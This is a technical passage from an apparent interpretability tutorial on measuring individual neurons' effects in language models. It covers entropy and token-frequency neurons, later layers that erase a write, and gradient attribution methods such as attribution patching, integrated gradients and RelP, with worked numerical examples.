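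This experiment measures only total effects, and its outcome is hard to attribute to the scale. The models always produced their most likely token, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest. (In models that add a bias after the normalisation, the order can change slightly.) The answers did switch, so the selected neurons probably also changed the logits directly. The scale is also a doubtful explanation in Llama-3-8B because the neurons' output vectors are short, and a short write can't change the scale much. Comparing the total effect with the fixed-scale effect would show whether these are entropy neurons in the original sense.

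*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It selects the ten neurons in each model's last layer by large norm and low LogitVar. In versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, eight to ten of these neurons were the same before and after post-training, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference. But this compares only weights, and the same neuron could activate more strongly after post-training and so have a larger effect. The method also returns ten neurons for any model, whether or not they act through the scale, so an ablation is still necessary.

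### Token frequency neurons

If a model has no information about the context, its best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's output moves closer to these frequencies as the model becomes less certain. They then looked for neurons that control this movement and called them token frequency neurons.

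Let f_t be the logarithm of token t's frequency, minus the average of that logarithm over the vocabulary. A neuron that adds c·f_t to each token t's logit multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by its frequency to the power c, apart from a constant that cancels. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, c = 0.1 doubles the ratio of its probability to the other's.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect works this way, they mean-ablated the neuron and recorded the change in loss. They then restored the part of the logits that lies along f and recorded the change again. If l is the vector of logits on the clean run and l′ the vector after ablation, the restored logits are

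l′ + [ (l − l′) · f / ‖f‖² ] f.

In the ratio 1 − DE/TE, DE is now the loss change with the frequency part restored, and TE is the full loss change. The ratio was about 0.6 for the clearest examples in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. Stolfo and colleagues call DE the direct effect, but the frequency part also goes straight from the neuron's write to the logits.

The neuron's full set of logit contributions therefore includes the frequency effect. A list of its ten most promoted tokens may not show this effect, because it consists of small changes across the whole vocabulary. Correlating u · e_t with f_t over all tokens would be a better check.

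One neuron in Pythia 410M moves the output towards the overall token frequencies and makes the model less confident, but unexpectedly does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Similarly, a few dimensions of the residual stream have unusually large values, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that removing them from the last layer makes models predict frequent tokens less often and rare ones more often.

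### Later layers that erase or amplify a write

The direct effect of a neuron before the last layer can also be wrong because later layers respond to what the neuron writes. In the earlier "Paris" example, a later layer cancelled 0.7 of a neuron's contribution of 1.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of such erasure in a small four-layer transformer. To follow a write b through the model, they used the projection ratio,

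PR(x, b) = x · b / ‖b‖²,

which measures how much of b the residual vector x contains. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head had written its output and stayed there through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it, so the ratio fell to 0.12. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first head's output from the values those six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the output, and did not merely happen to point the other way.

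Reading this head's logit contributions directly gave misleading results. The model correctly continued "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the head's contributions appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as its input, its apparent support for "bottom" hardly changed. The head was writing much the same vector whatever the text, and later heads were removing most of it. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking contributions on prompts with different correct answers and running activation patching. This was one head in one small model, and they don't claim that erasure is equally strong elsewhere.

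Neurons can also erase an attention head's output. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, then examined that layer's neurons on the tokens where it compensated most. The neuron that compensated most usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the clean run, and a less negative one after the head's output was replaced. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and none ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens, so a fixed list of "erasing neurons" would probably miss most of the effect.

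The projection ratio can be misleading for single neurons because their writes are short. If the residual vector is 100 times as long as the write and otherwise points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, chance overlap alone gives a ratio of about 3.6, positive or negative. Subtracting the ablated run's residual vector from the clean run's removes this overlap. If the ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, the projection ratio of the difference is exactly 1 just after the neuron's layer, and later values show how much of the neuron's effect along the write direction survives.

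Evidence from larger models suggests that erasure is most common in the first half of the model, after a few early layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems. After the early layers, the similarity was mostly negative until around the middle of the model, where it turned positive. They interpret negative values as erasing existing information and positive values as strengthening it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the layer where the average similarity turns positive as a measure of a model's "effective depth".

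Cosine similarity describes a whole layer's output, so it can't show what happens to a single neuron's contribution. It can also miss new information that a layer adds while erasing something else, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. In their other experiment, which is more informative here, skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the outputs of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, although the second-half layers still mattered for the prediction. If single neurons behave similarly, direct effects should be a better guide in the second half of a model than in the first.

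### Comparing the effects for one neuron

Three calculations on the same prompts, with the same baseline, separate the cases:

1. Replace the neuron's write in the final residual vector and keep the old normalisation scale.
2. Make the same replacement and recompute the scale.
3. Rerun the model from the neuron's layer, with everything recomputed.

The first two need no rerun, and the second and third are the same for a neuron in the last layer. All three should use log-probability or KL, because a change in scale affects raw logits in ways that may not affect the probabilities. With log-probability or loss, averaging the absolute changes is best, because an entropy neuron helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

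| Fixed scale | Recomputed scale | Full rerun | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Similar | Similar | The neuron changes the logits directly |
| Near zero | Large | Large | The neuron acts through the final scale |
| Near zero | Near zero | Large | Later layers read the write, as with query neurons |
| Moderate | Moderate | Larger, same sign | Later layers amplify the write |
| Large | Large | Near zero | Later layers erase the write, or compensate for its loss |

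What counts as a large difference depends on the layer, so it helps to run the same calculations on about 100 random neurons from that layer.

If the second calculation gives a much larger effect than the first, the next step is to check the neuron's ρ and whether ablating it changes the entropy without changing the top token. If the effect nearly disappears in the full rerun, the direct effects of later components can help distinguish erasure of the neuron's write from compensation for its loss. A component that erases the write has a negative direct effect on the target in the clean run, and this effect shrinks towards zero after the ablation. A component that compensates has little direct effect in the clean run and supports the target only after the ablation.

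## Estimating the change with gradients

Measuring every neuron's total effect exactly requires rerunning the model once per neuron. Gradients estimate the effects of all neurons at once, with about one extra pass through the model. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with each neuron's activation, so it is accurate for small changes and can be badly wrong for large ones.

### Activation times gradient

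Let M be the quantity the experimenter measures, such as the log-probability of the target token. The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes as a neuron's activation a changes and the activations that depend on it change in turn. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this rate for every neuron at every token position in a single backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

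If the rate stayed the same all the way down to an activation of zero, removing the neuron would lower M by the activation times the rate:

M(a) − M(0) ≈ a · ∂M/∂a.

Activation times gradient is therefore the first-order estimate of zero ablation, meaning that it keeps only the straight-line part of the response. The same reasoning works for any other baseline a′:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

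Researchers call this more general estimate attribution patching. The neuron from the earlier example has an activation of 5 on "The capital of France is", 4.9 on the matching prompt about Italy and 3 on average. If its gradient is 0.2 nats per unit, the estimated change is −1 nat for zero ablation, −0.4 for mean ablation and −0.02 for the value from the Italy prompt. The same gradient can be used for all three baselines, though the last also needs a forward pass on the Italy prompt. The largest term the estimate omits grows with the square of the distance from a to a′, so the error should be about six times as large for zero ablation as for mean ablation.

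The backward pass runs through all the later layers and the final normalisation. Unlike a neuron's logit contribution, the estimate therefore includes the effects of neurons at the position of "France" and of neurons that act through the normalisation scale.

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) used activation times gradient to look for neurons that help models answer questions about everyday life in different countries. Suppressing the neurons they selected, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% and left most other language tasks largely unaffected. They scored each neuron by its largest value at any one token position. Summing the values over positions would instead give the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the neuron at every position. The maximum ignores positions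 where the neuron lowers the probability of the answer, so it can favour neurons whose effects mostly cancel across positions.

### The size of the error on the direct path

The four-token example makes it possible to compare the estimate with the truth. When later layers and the normalisation scale stay fixed, the estimate for log p(w) is

a · ∂ log p(w)/∂a = b_w − Σ_t p(t | x+v) b_t,

the neuron's contribution to the target's logit minus its mean contribution under the clean distribution. The exact increase is b_w − L. For the write [3, 1, 1, 1], token 1 has a clean probability of 0.197, so the mean contribution is 1.39 and the estimate for token 1 is 1.61. The true increase is 1.81.

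A second-order estimate also takes into account how the gradient itself changes. Here this adds half the variance of the contributions under the clean distribution:

| Write and target | True increase (nats) | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 1, 1], token 1 | +1.81 | +1.61 | +1.92 |
| [3, 1, 1, 1], token 4 | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.08 |
| [1, 1, 1, 3], token 4 | +0.37 | +0.14 | +0.27 |

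The first-order estimate is too low by 0.21 in both of the first two rows. The error is the mean contribution minus L, which equals KL(with ‖ without). KL is never negative, so on the direct path the gradient always underestimates the log-probability increase, by the same amount for every token. If a neuron has a KL of 0.2 and raises the target's log-probability by 0.1, its estimated score is −0.1, and it looks like a suppressor. Most neurons have a far smaller KL, so this error hardly matters for them. Adding the second-order term overcorrects, but it reduces the size of the error from 0.21 to about 0.11.

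The last row shows saturation. The gradient measures the response at token 4's clean probability of 0.93, so it misses most of the rise to that probability. By the gradient estimate, the first neuron's effect on token 1 is more than 11 times the second neuron's effect on token 4, but the true ratio is about 5.

When M is a logit difference, this error does not arise on the direct path, because the difference is linear in the logits. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested attribution patching with the log-probability of the target instead, partly because a logit difference might make the method look better than it is.

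### A first-order score for KL is always zero

Attribution patching fails completely for KL because the gradient it uses is zero for every neuron, however important. The KL divergence between the clean distribution and the distribution with the activation set to a′ is a smooth function of a′. It is never negative and is zero when a′ = a, so the clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Any nonzero scores are rounding errors.

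The first term that isn't zero is the second-order one:

KL ≈ ½ (a′ − a)² · Σ_t p(t) (∂ log p(t)/∂a)².

The sum is the average squared gradient of a token's log-probability, with tokens weighted by their clean probability. We can estimate it by drawing a few tokens from the clean distribution, running a backward pass for each and averaging the squared gradients. Each backward pass computes the gradient for every neuron.

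On the direct path, this estimate is half the variance of the neuron's logit contributions, now under the clean distribution. It is 0.32 for the write [3, 1, 1, 1] and 0.13 for [1, 1, 1, 3], while the true values of KL(with ‖ without) are 0.21 and 0.23. The estimate ranks these two neurons in the wrong order when the writes are this large, but it should be adequate for making a shortlist when they are small.

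### Gradients before and after the activation function

A neuron's activation function is nonlinear, so the estimate depends on whether the experimenter takes the gradient with respect to the function's input or its output. Yamamoto and colleagues use the input. They study models with gated MLPs and score z = w_gate · x, the inner product with the gate's input vector, before the Swish function. Setting z to zero also sets the whole activation to zero, so the exact effect of the ablation is the same in both cases, but the estimates differ.

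Suppose z = −2. Swish(−2) is about −0.24, so setting z to zero increases Swish by about 0.24. But the slope of Swish at −2 is about −0.09, so a straight-line estimate gives a decrease of about 0.18. The estimate has the wrong sign whenever z is below about −1.28. Taking the gradient with respect to a, after the activation function and the gated product, avoids this problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend the output side for the same reason.

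The difference is large in practice. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact reruns in several models. On the input side of the activation function, the median error for neurons was about 35% in Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B and 33% in GPT-2 Small. On the output side, it was 4.3% in Pythia-410M and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. These models have plain MLPs, and the paper did not test single neurons in gated MLPs.

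The paper concludes that most of the error comes from the network after the component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the curvature f″(z) of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on f″(z) produced errors of more than 750%. For neurons, this conclusion doesn't fit the medians well. The two gradients pass through the same later layers and differ only in whether they include the neuron's activation function, yet one has about eight times the error of the other in Pythia-410M.

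The failed correction is also weak evidence. By the chain rule, the activation function contributes f″(z) · ∂M/∂a to the curvature. Zhang and Wang write the correction as ½f″(z)δ², where δ is the change in z, and leave out the factor ∂M/∂a. Without it, the correction would fail even if the activation function caused all the error. Their explanation may still be right for attention heads and for the small error that remains on the output side.

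### Integrated gradients

One way to deal with saturation is to average the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the clean activation. Dai and colleagues used this method, called integrated gradients, to find knowledge neurons in BERT. With P(a) as the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is a, the score is

a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα,

where P′ is the gradient and α moves from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals P(a) − P(0), the exact effect of zero ablation. The property that scores add up to the whole change in the output is called completeness.

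In practice, an average over a number of steps approximates the integral, and Dai and colleagues used 20. For the saturated neuron in the table above, 20 steps give a log-probability increase of 0.35, close to the true 0.37, while a single gradient gives 0.14. Integrated gradients also works for KL, since the slope is zero only at the clean end of the path.

For a single neuron, however, the method has no advantage, because it takes 20 gradient computations to approximate a number that one rerun gives exactly. It saves time only if many neurons move along the path together. Dai and colleagues must have moved them together, because they report 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts for each. Scoring BERT's 36,864 neurons one at a time at that speed would have required about half a million gradient computations per second.

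If all the neurons in a layer move from zero to their clean values together, their scores add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Each neuron's score then depends partly on how it interacts with the others, so it no longer equals the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

Another version instead changes the model's input gradually from one prompt's token vectors to another's, which changes the activations in turn. Arora and colleagues point out that a common form of this calculation is slightly wrong, because it multiplies a neuron's average gradient by its total change in activation. The correct calculation multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step, then adds up the results. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 only in the last tenth of the path, and its gradient is 2 there and zero before that. The correct calculation gives 2, while the common one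 gives 0.2.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass alone but changes the backward pass so that the model behaves like a simpler one. For Llama-style models, it has four rules:

1. Treat the scale in each normalisation step as a constant.
2. Treat the attention weights as constants.
3. Write the Swish function as z · σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, and treat σ(z) as a constant.
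4. Halve the gradient where a gated MLP multiplies two inner products.

The score is then activation times gradient, or the difference from a baseline times gradient, as in attribution patching.

The fourth rule prevents double counting. If the two factors in a gated product are 2 and 1.5, their product is 3. Multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 6, and halving that sum gives 3 again. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the scores satisfy completeness, so the total stays the same from layer to layer without averaging over steps.

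The third rule replaces the slope of Swish at z with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve at z. For z = −2, this slope, the frozen factor, is 0.12. Multiplying it by z gives −0.24, the value of Swish there, so the rule gives the correct change when z goes to zero. But removing one earlier neuron usually changes z only slightly, and then the ordinary slope of −0.09, which has the opposite sign, is accurate. A RelP score is better understood as a neuron's share of the output than as an estimate of the effect of removing it.

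Because of the first two rules, an entropy neuron that acts only through the final normalisation gets a score of zero, and the score also omits any effect a neuron has by changing where later heads attend.

### Small circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. A typical prompt is "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of prompts per pattern for scoring and 40 for testing. The prompts in each pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and M was the logit difference between the two verb forms. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

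The first test of a set of high-scoring neurons replaced all other MLP neurons with their mean activations and measured the fraction of the model's preference for the correct verb that remained, called the set's faithfulness. The second test ablated only the chosen neurons, which should remove the preference. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes and needed more neurons to do as well.

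The attention heads kept running in these tests, so the 200 neurons don't carry out the task alone. The comparison also doesn't show how much the frozen nonlinearities contributed, because Arora and colleagues did not test ordinary activation times gradient on neurons. They did compare it with RelP on the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers attention heads and whole MLP layers but not neurons. Both methods had an average error of 0.08 on that benchmark, while two versions of integrated gradients had 0.10 and 0.16.

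They also scored the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they kept the strongest 10% of possible connections and retained more than 80% of the model's preference. This worked best when they blocked gradients through the MLP layers in between, so that each score measured only the direct effect of one neuron on another.

In another experiment, they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons with the highest RelP scores and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions fit the question, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

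In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP in the same way on Pythia models at different stages of training, and treated the scores only as hypotheses. They ranked the neurons at the subject's position, then increased the number of top neurons until two interventions each had at least half of the full effect: replacing the neurons' activations with their means, and swapping in their values from the sentence with the other subject. In Pythia-1B, this took 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps and 21 after 18,000, although the model was already good at agreement after 2,000. By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the agreement behaviour. The interventions support these results even if the scores are inaccurate, but a neuron that RelP wrongly ranked low would not have been tested.

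### Saturation and cancellation

When attribution patching is used to choose which components to rerun, a score that is too high does little harm because the rerun exposes the mistake, but a component whose score is too low may never be rerun. Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic study of these misses, in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

They found two main causes. The first is saturation, especially in attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change to its inputs has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change may move the attention elsewhere. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them. This correction applies to the inputs of attention heads and doesn't help with neurons.

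The second cause, cancellation, does affect neurons. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1 nat and later layers offset 0.9 of it, leaving a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the offset by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking gradients through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. When the blocked layer is the one causing the offset, the score from that pass reflects the neuron's full direct effect.

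On a prompt that asks Pythia-12B for the country of a city, this greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed most badly. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit, because the cancellation usually depended on the particular prompt. Later evidence suggests that the extra passes are often unnecessary for neurons. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tried the improved ranking on all the neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B. After they replaced the highest-ranked estimates with exact measurements, the remaining error was almost the same with the improved ranking as with the ordinary one (1.29% for both on one of the three tasks).

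Kramár and colleagues also offer a check for important components that the ranking missed. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the results with and without each component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any missed component. The limit depends on the effects of the components in a subset roughly adding up.

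### Reliability scores and second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang propose a way to tell which estimates to distrust before running any exact test. For a single neuron, their reliability score is

R = ½ |M″(a)| (a′ − a)² / |first-order estimate|,

where M″(a) is the second derivative of M. It compares the first term that the estimate leaves out with the estimate itself, so despite the name, a high value means low reliability. In the four-token table, R is 0.20 for the first row, 0.80 for the second and 0.93 for the third. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the second and third rows, whose errors are indeed large relative to the estimates.

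On 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all the components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

Adding the second-order term to the estimate gives a corrected score. Computing this term takes a Hessian-vector product (the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives), which requires a second backward pass through the gradient calculation. Most of the evidence for the correction comes from attention heads. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error for the five most important heads ranged from 7% to 69% without the correction. The correction reduced the error in every case but one, where the change in activation was too large and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting that change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

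For neurons, the correction's benefit depends on where the experimenter takes the gradient. In Pythia-410M, the correction reduced the median error from 35% to 12% on the input side of the activation function, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% on the output side. Zhang and Wang advise using plain attribution patching on the output side.

The correction also takes more computation for neurons than it first appears. Zhang and Wang suggest computing it for all components with a single Hessian-vector product. That product combines each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others, and the interactions can be much larger. For the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the interactions were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature. Computing a separate product for each neuron avoids the mixing but is slow. In Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons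 this way took about 19 seconds, while rerunning the model for all 14,336 neurons in a layer took between 53 and 125 seconds. Rerunning the model was therefore 8 to 20 times faster per neuron and gives an exact measurement, so it is the better choice for a neuron that R flags.

### Correction from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues use exact measurements of some neurons to improve the estimates for the others. They found that on a single prompt, the estimation errors for many neurons in a layer have the same sign. They therefore measure 64 neurons exactly, chosen to cover the full range of estimates, and take the median error. They add this median to every estimate they haven't checked, then use another 192 reruns to measure the neurons with the largest estimates.

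They tested this on all the MLP neurons in three layers of each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with tasks on names, facts and subject-verb agreement. Compared with spending the same time only on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates, the method reduced the average error by 17 to 26% in Gemma and by 11 to 24% in the Qwen models. The sample has to be representative, because the average error rose in eight of nine settings when they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

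Part of the shared error may be rounding. Each exact effect is the output of a rerun minus the output of the same clean run, so a rounding error in the clean output shifts every effect by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final step of the reference runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the improvement in Gemma fell to between 10 and 23%. They kept the rest of the model in 32-bit arithmetic, so this doesn't establish how much of the error comes from rounding.

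The errors before correction are more important for someone who only wants to rank neurons. Plain attribution patching was off by 1.4 to 1.8% in Gemma, measured as the sum of all errors divided by the sum of all effects. Both ways of allocating the exact measurements found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons. These figures give more weight to neurons with larger effects, so they are more reassuring than the medians from Pythia, which mostly describe neurons with little effect. They cover three layers per model, counterfactual baselines and a logit difference, which is the measure most favourable to gradients. The error could be larger for log-probability or zero ablation.

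Zhang and colleagues also tried applying corrections from earlier prompts to new ones, but only for attention heads. On factual questions, this reduced the error in a head's estimated average effect by 75 to 79%. On the task with names, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its errors on those prompts were not typical.

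## Activation size, gradients and output change tested against each other

The simplest way to rank neurons is by how strongly they activate. This needs only a forward pass and no target token, but a strong activation doesn't show what the neuron does to the output. In two published tests, rankings by activation size did much worse than the best rankings that take the output into account. It is less clear which output-based score is best, because the tests cover different scores and measure different things.

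### Scores that use only the activation

There are three main versions:

- activation size, |a|;
- write length, |a|·‖u‖, the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream;
- standardised activation, |a − ā|/σ, where ā and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over a set of texts.

None of them uses the unembedding or the later layers. Suppose the final logits are again 4 for "Paris", 2 for "London" and 1 for "a", so that "Paris" has a probability of 0.84. Three neurons have output vectors of length 1, which makes their write length equal to their activation size:

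| Neuron | Activation | Mean and standard deviation | Standardised activation | Adds to the logits | "Paris" without the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.9 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 for every token | 0.84 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 for "London" | 0.91 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 for "Paris" | 0.75 |

Only neuron C supports the answer, but none of the scores ranks it first. Neuron A has the largest activation but no effect on the probabilities. Neuron B has the largest standardised activation, but it promotes a competing answer.

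In gated MLPs, doubling a neuron's input vector w_in and halving its output vector u doubles |a| without changing the model's output. A difference in activation size between two neurons may therefore reflect only how training divided the scale between each neuron's input and output vectors. The same rescaling halves the gradient with respect to a, so comparing gradients is also unreliable. Write length, standardised activation and activation times gradient all stay the same.

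Activation-only scores are still useful. They take almost no extra compute, because the forward pass already computes every activation, and they can identify neurons whose direct effect must be small. A neuron's direct contribution to a logit can't exceed the length of its write (the vector it adds to the residual stream) times the length of the token's unembedding vector, so a neuron with a very short write can't directly change any logit much. A long write may also have little effect, so write length is better for ruling neurons out than for finding important ones.

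Averaging ‖v‖² over a sample of texts suits pruning, where the aim is to find neurons that the model can do without on any text. Removing a neuron changes its layer's output by exactly v, so this average is the mean squared error that the removal causes in that layer. Wanda, a widely used method for pruning individual weights, similarly multiplies each weight's absolute value by the norm of its input over a sample of texts, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. The sample needs to be varied because few neurons that are inactive on one text stay inactive on all others. An error of a given size can matter more in some directions than in others, as entropy neurons show.

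Activations can also be better than gradients for identifying a text's topic. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025) classified news articles by topic using votes from selected neurons. In four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, votes based on activations were right 85 to 88% of the time, and votes based on estimated gradients were right 70 to 81% of the time. On questions of fact and common sense, the two methods were about equally accurate. If a neuron responds to sports news, its activation is a good sign that an article is about sport, whether or not the neuron affects the model's next token.

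### Removing ten neurons chosen by each score

Yu and Ananiadou compared log-probability increase with seven other scores on their fact-recall prompts. For each prompt and each score, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons and reran the model. The table gives the average probability and log-probability of the correct answer. "Rank" is the correct answer's position when tokens are ordered by how strongly the neuron's output vector promotes them.

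| Score used to choose the ten neurons | Llama-7B, probability | Llama-7B, log-probability | GPT2-large, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 21.5% | −2.24 | 7.1% |
| Log-probability increase | 9.2% | −3.91 | 3.4% |
| Probability increase | 10.0% | −3.57 | 3.7% |
| Target's log-probability, decoding the write alone | 10.8% | −3.35 | 3.6% |
| Activation size divided by rank | 13.0% | −3.06 | 4.0% |
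| One divided by rank | 18.1% | −2.49 | 5.8% |
| Length of the output vector | 21.3% | −2.25 | 7.1% |
| Write length | 22.6% | −2.39 | 8.1% |
| Activation size | 22.9% | −2.35 | 8.6% |

Removing the ten most active neurons made the answer slightly more likely on average in both models. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many strongly active neurons promote tokens that compete with the answer, as neuron B does in the example above.

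Most of the difference between scores comes from whether they depend on the target. Dividing activation size by the target's rank lowered the probability in Llama-7B from 22.9% to 13.0%. Using the rank without the activation lowered it only to 18.1%, so activation size is useful as a multiplier even though it fails alone. Log-probability increase adds the write to the residual vector before decoding, which gave a smaller improvement over decoding the write alone, from 10.8% to 9.2%.

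Removing the most active neurons in Llama-7B raised the answer's average probability but lowered its average log-probability by 0.11 nats. The answer must therefore have become more likely on some prompts and less likely on others. Average probability depends mostly on prompts where the answer was already likely, so one possible explanation is that some of these neurons make the model less confident in general. If so, they matter to the output even though they don't support the answer.

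The test measured only effects on the correct answer, so it can't settle how well activation size measures a neuron's overall importance. Activation size doesn't take the correct answer into account, so it was likely to do badly. Measuring the KL divergence from the original output distribution would have been a fairer test of a score that has no target token. The result does show that activation size is a poor way to find neurons that support a particular token.

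The test also suits log-probability increase because zeroing a neuron removes exactly the write that this score measures. The score that divides activation size by rank ignores the activation's sign. In Llama-7B, where activations can be negative, a neuron whose output vector ranks the answer first may be suppressing it, which could partly explain why dividing by rank did worse than decoding the write.

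Yu and Ananiadou left out gradient methods, which they considered too computationally intensive to apply to single neurons. Methods that take many passes per neuron are, but activation times gradient needs only one backward pass for all neurons.

### Slopes measured by small shifts in activation

Zhao and colleagues did include gradients. They shifted one neuron's activation at a time, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual question. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the neuron empirical gradient. For example, if raising an activation by 1 raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.41, the slope is about 0.01.

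For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the change in probability was close to linear in the shift for most neurons. The correlation between the two was at least 0.95 for 94% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama2-7B, 92% in Llama2-70B and 88% in BERT-large. This is encouraging for gradient estimates, although a correlation of 0.95 allows a fair amount of curvature. For example, a neuron could meet the threshold even if shifting it up by 2 raised the probability about four times as much as shifting it down by 2 lowered it.

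Measuring each slope took 100 runs over the full range of shifts, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a faster estimate. They compared four methods with the measured slopes of 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts:

| Method | Correlation, Llama2-7B | Correlation, Llama2-13B | Run time, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurGrad (their method) | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.16 s |
| Log-probability increase | 0.65 | 0.11 | 6.1 s |
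| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.73 | 19.3 s |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.15 s |

Log-probability increase needs only one forward pass, but it took about 40 times as long to compute as the gradient because it requires decoding every neuron's write.

The low correlations for the ordinary gradient are surprising. If the probability changes almost linearly with the activation, the gradient should be close to the measured slope. Its size was: averaged over six models, the correlation between the absolute values was 0.96. But the signs often disagreed, and in the three BERT models the correlation between the gradient and the slope was about −0.9. NeurGrad fixes this by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation:

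estimated slope = sign(a) · ∂p/∂a.

The most likely explanation is a different sign convention for the shifts. Zhao and colleagues don't define the sign of a shift, but their formula is exactly right if a positive shift moves the activation away from zero. A positive shift of 0.5 would then change an activation of −1 to −1.5, while the ordinary gradient measures the effect of increasing it towards −0.5.

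This would also explain the pattern across models. BERT's activations can't fall below about −0.17 and average −0.04, so most are probably slightly negative, which would reverse the sign for most neurons. Llama2's gated neurons have activations of both signs, so the reversals would largely cancel and leave a correlation near zero, as in the table.

*Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the first report on the method, gives the formula with an extra minus sign, which is probably a mistake. Because the BERT activations are mostly negative, that version would leave the gradients nearly unchanged, and the estimate would have a strong negative correlation with the slopes. The report instead gives correlations above 0.99.

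If this reading is correct, the ordinary gradient has the right sign for the effect of increasing a. Multiplying it by the sign of the activation is correct only for the effect of strengthening the neuron, meaning increasing |a|. Activation times gradient needs no correction because it already includes the activation's sign.

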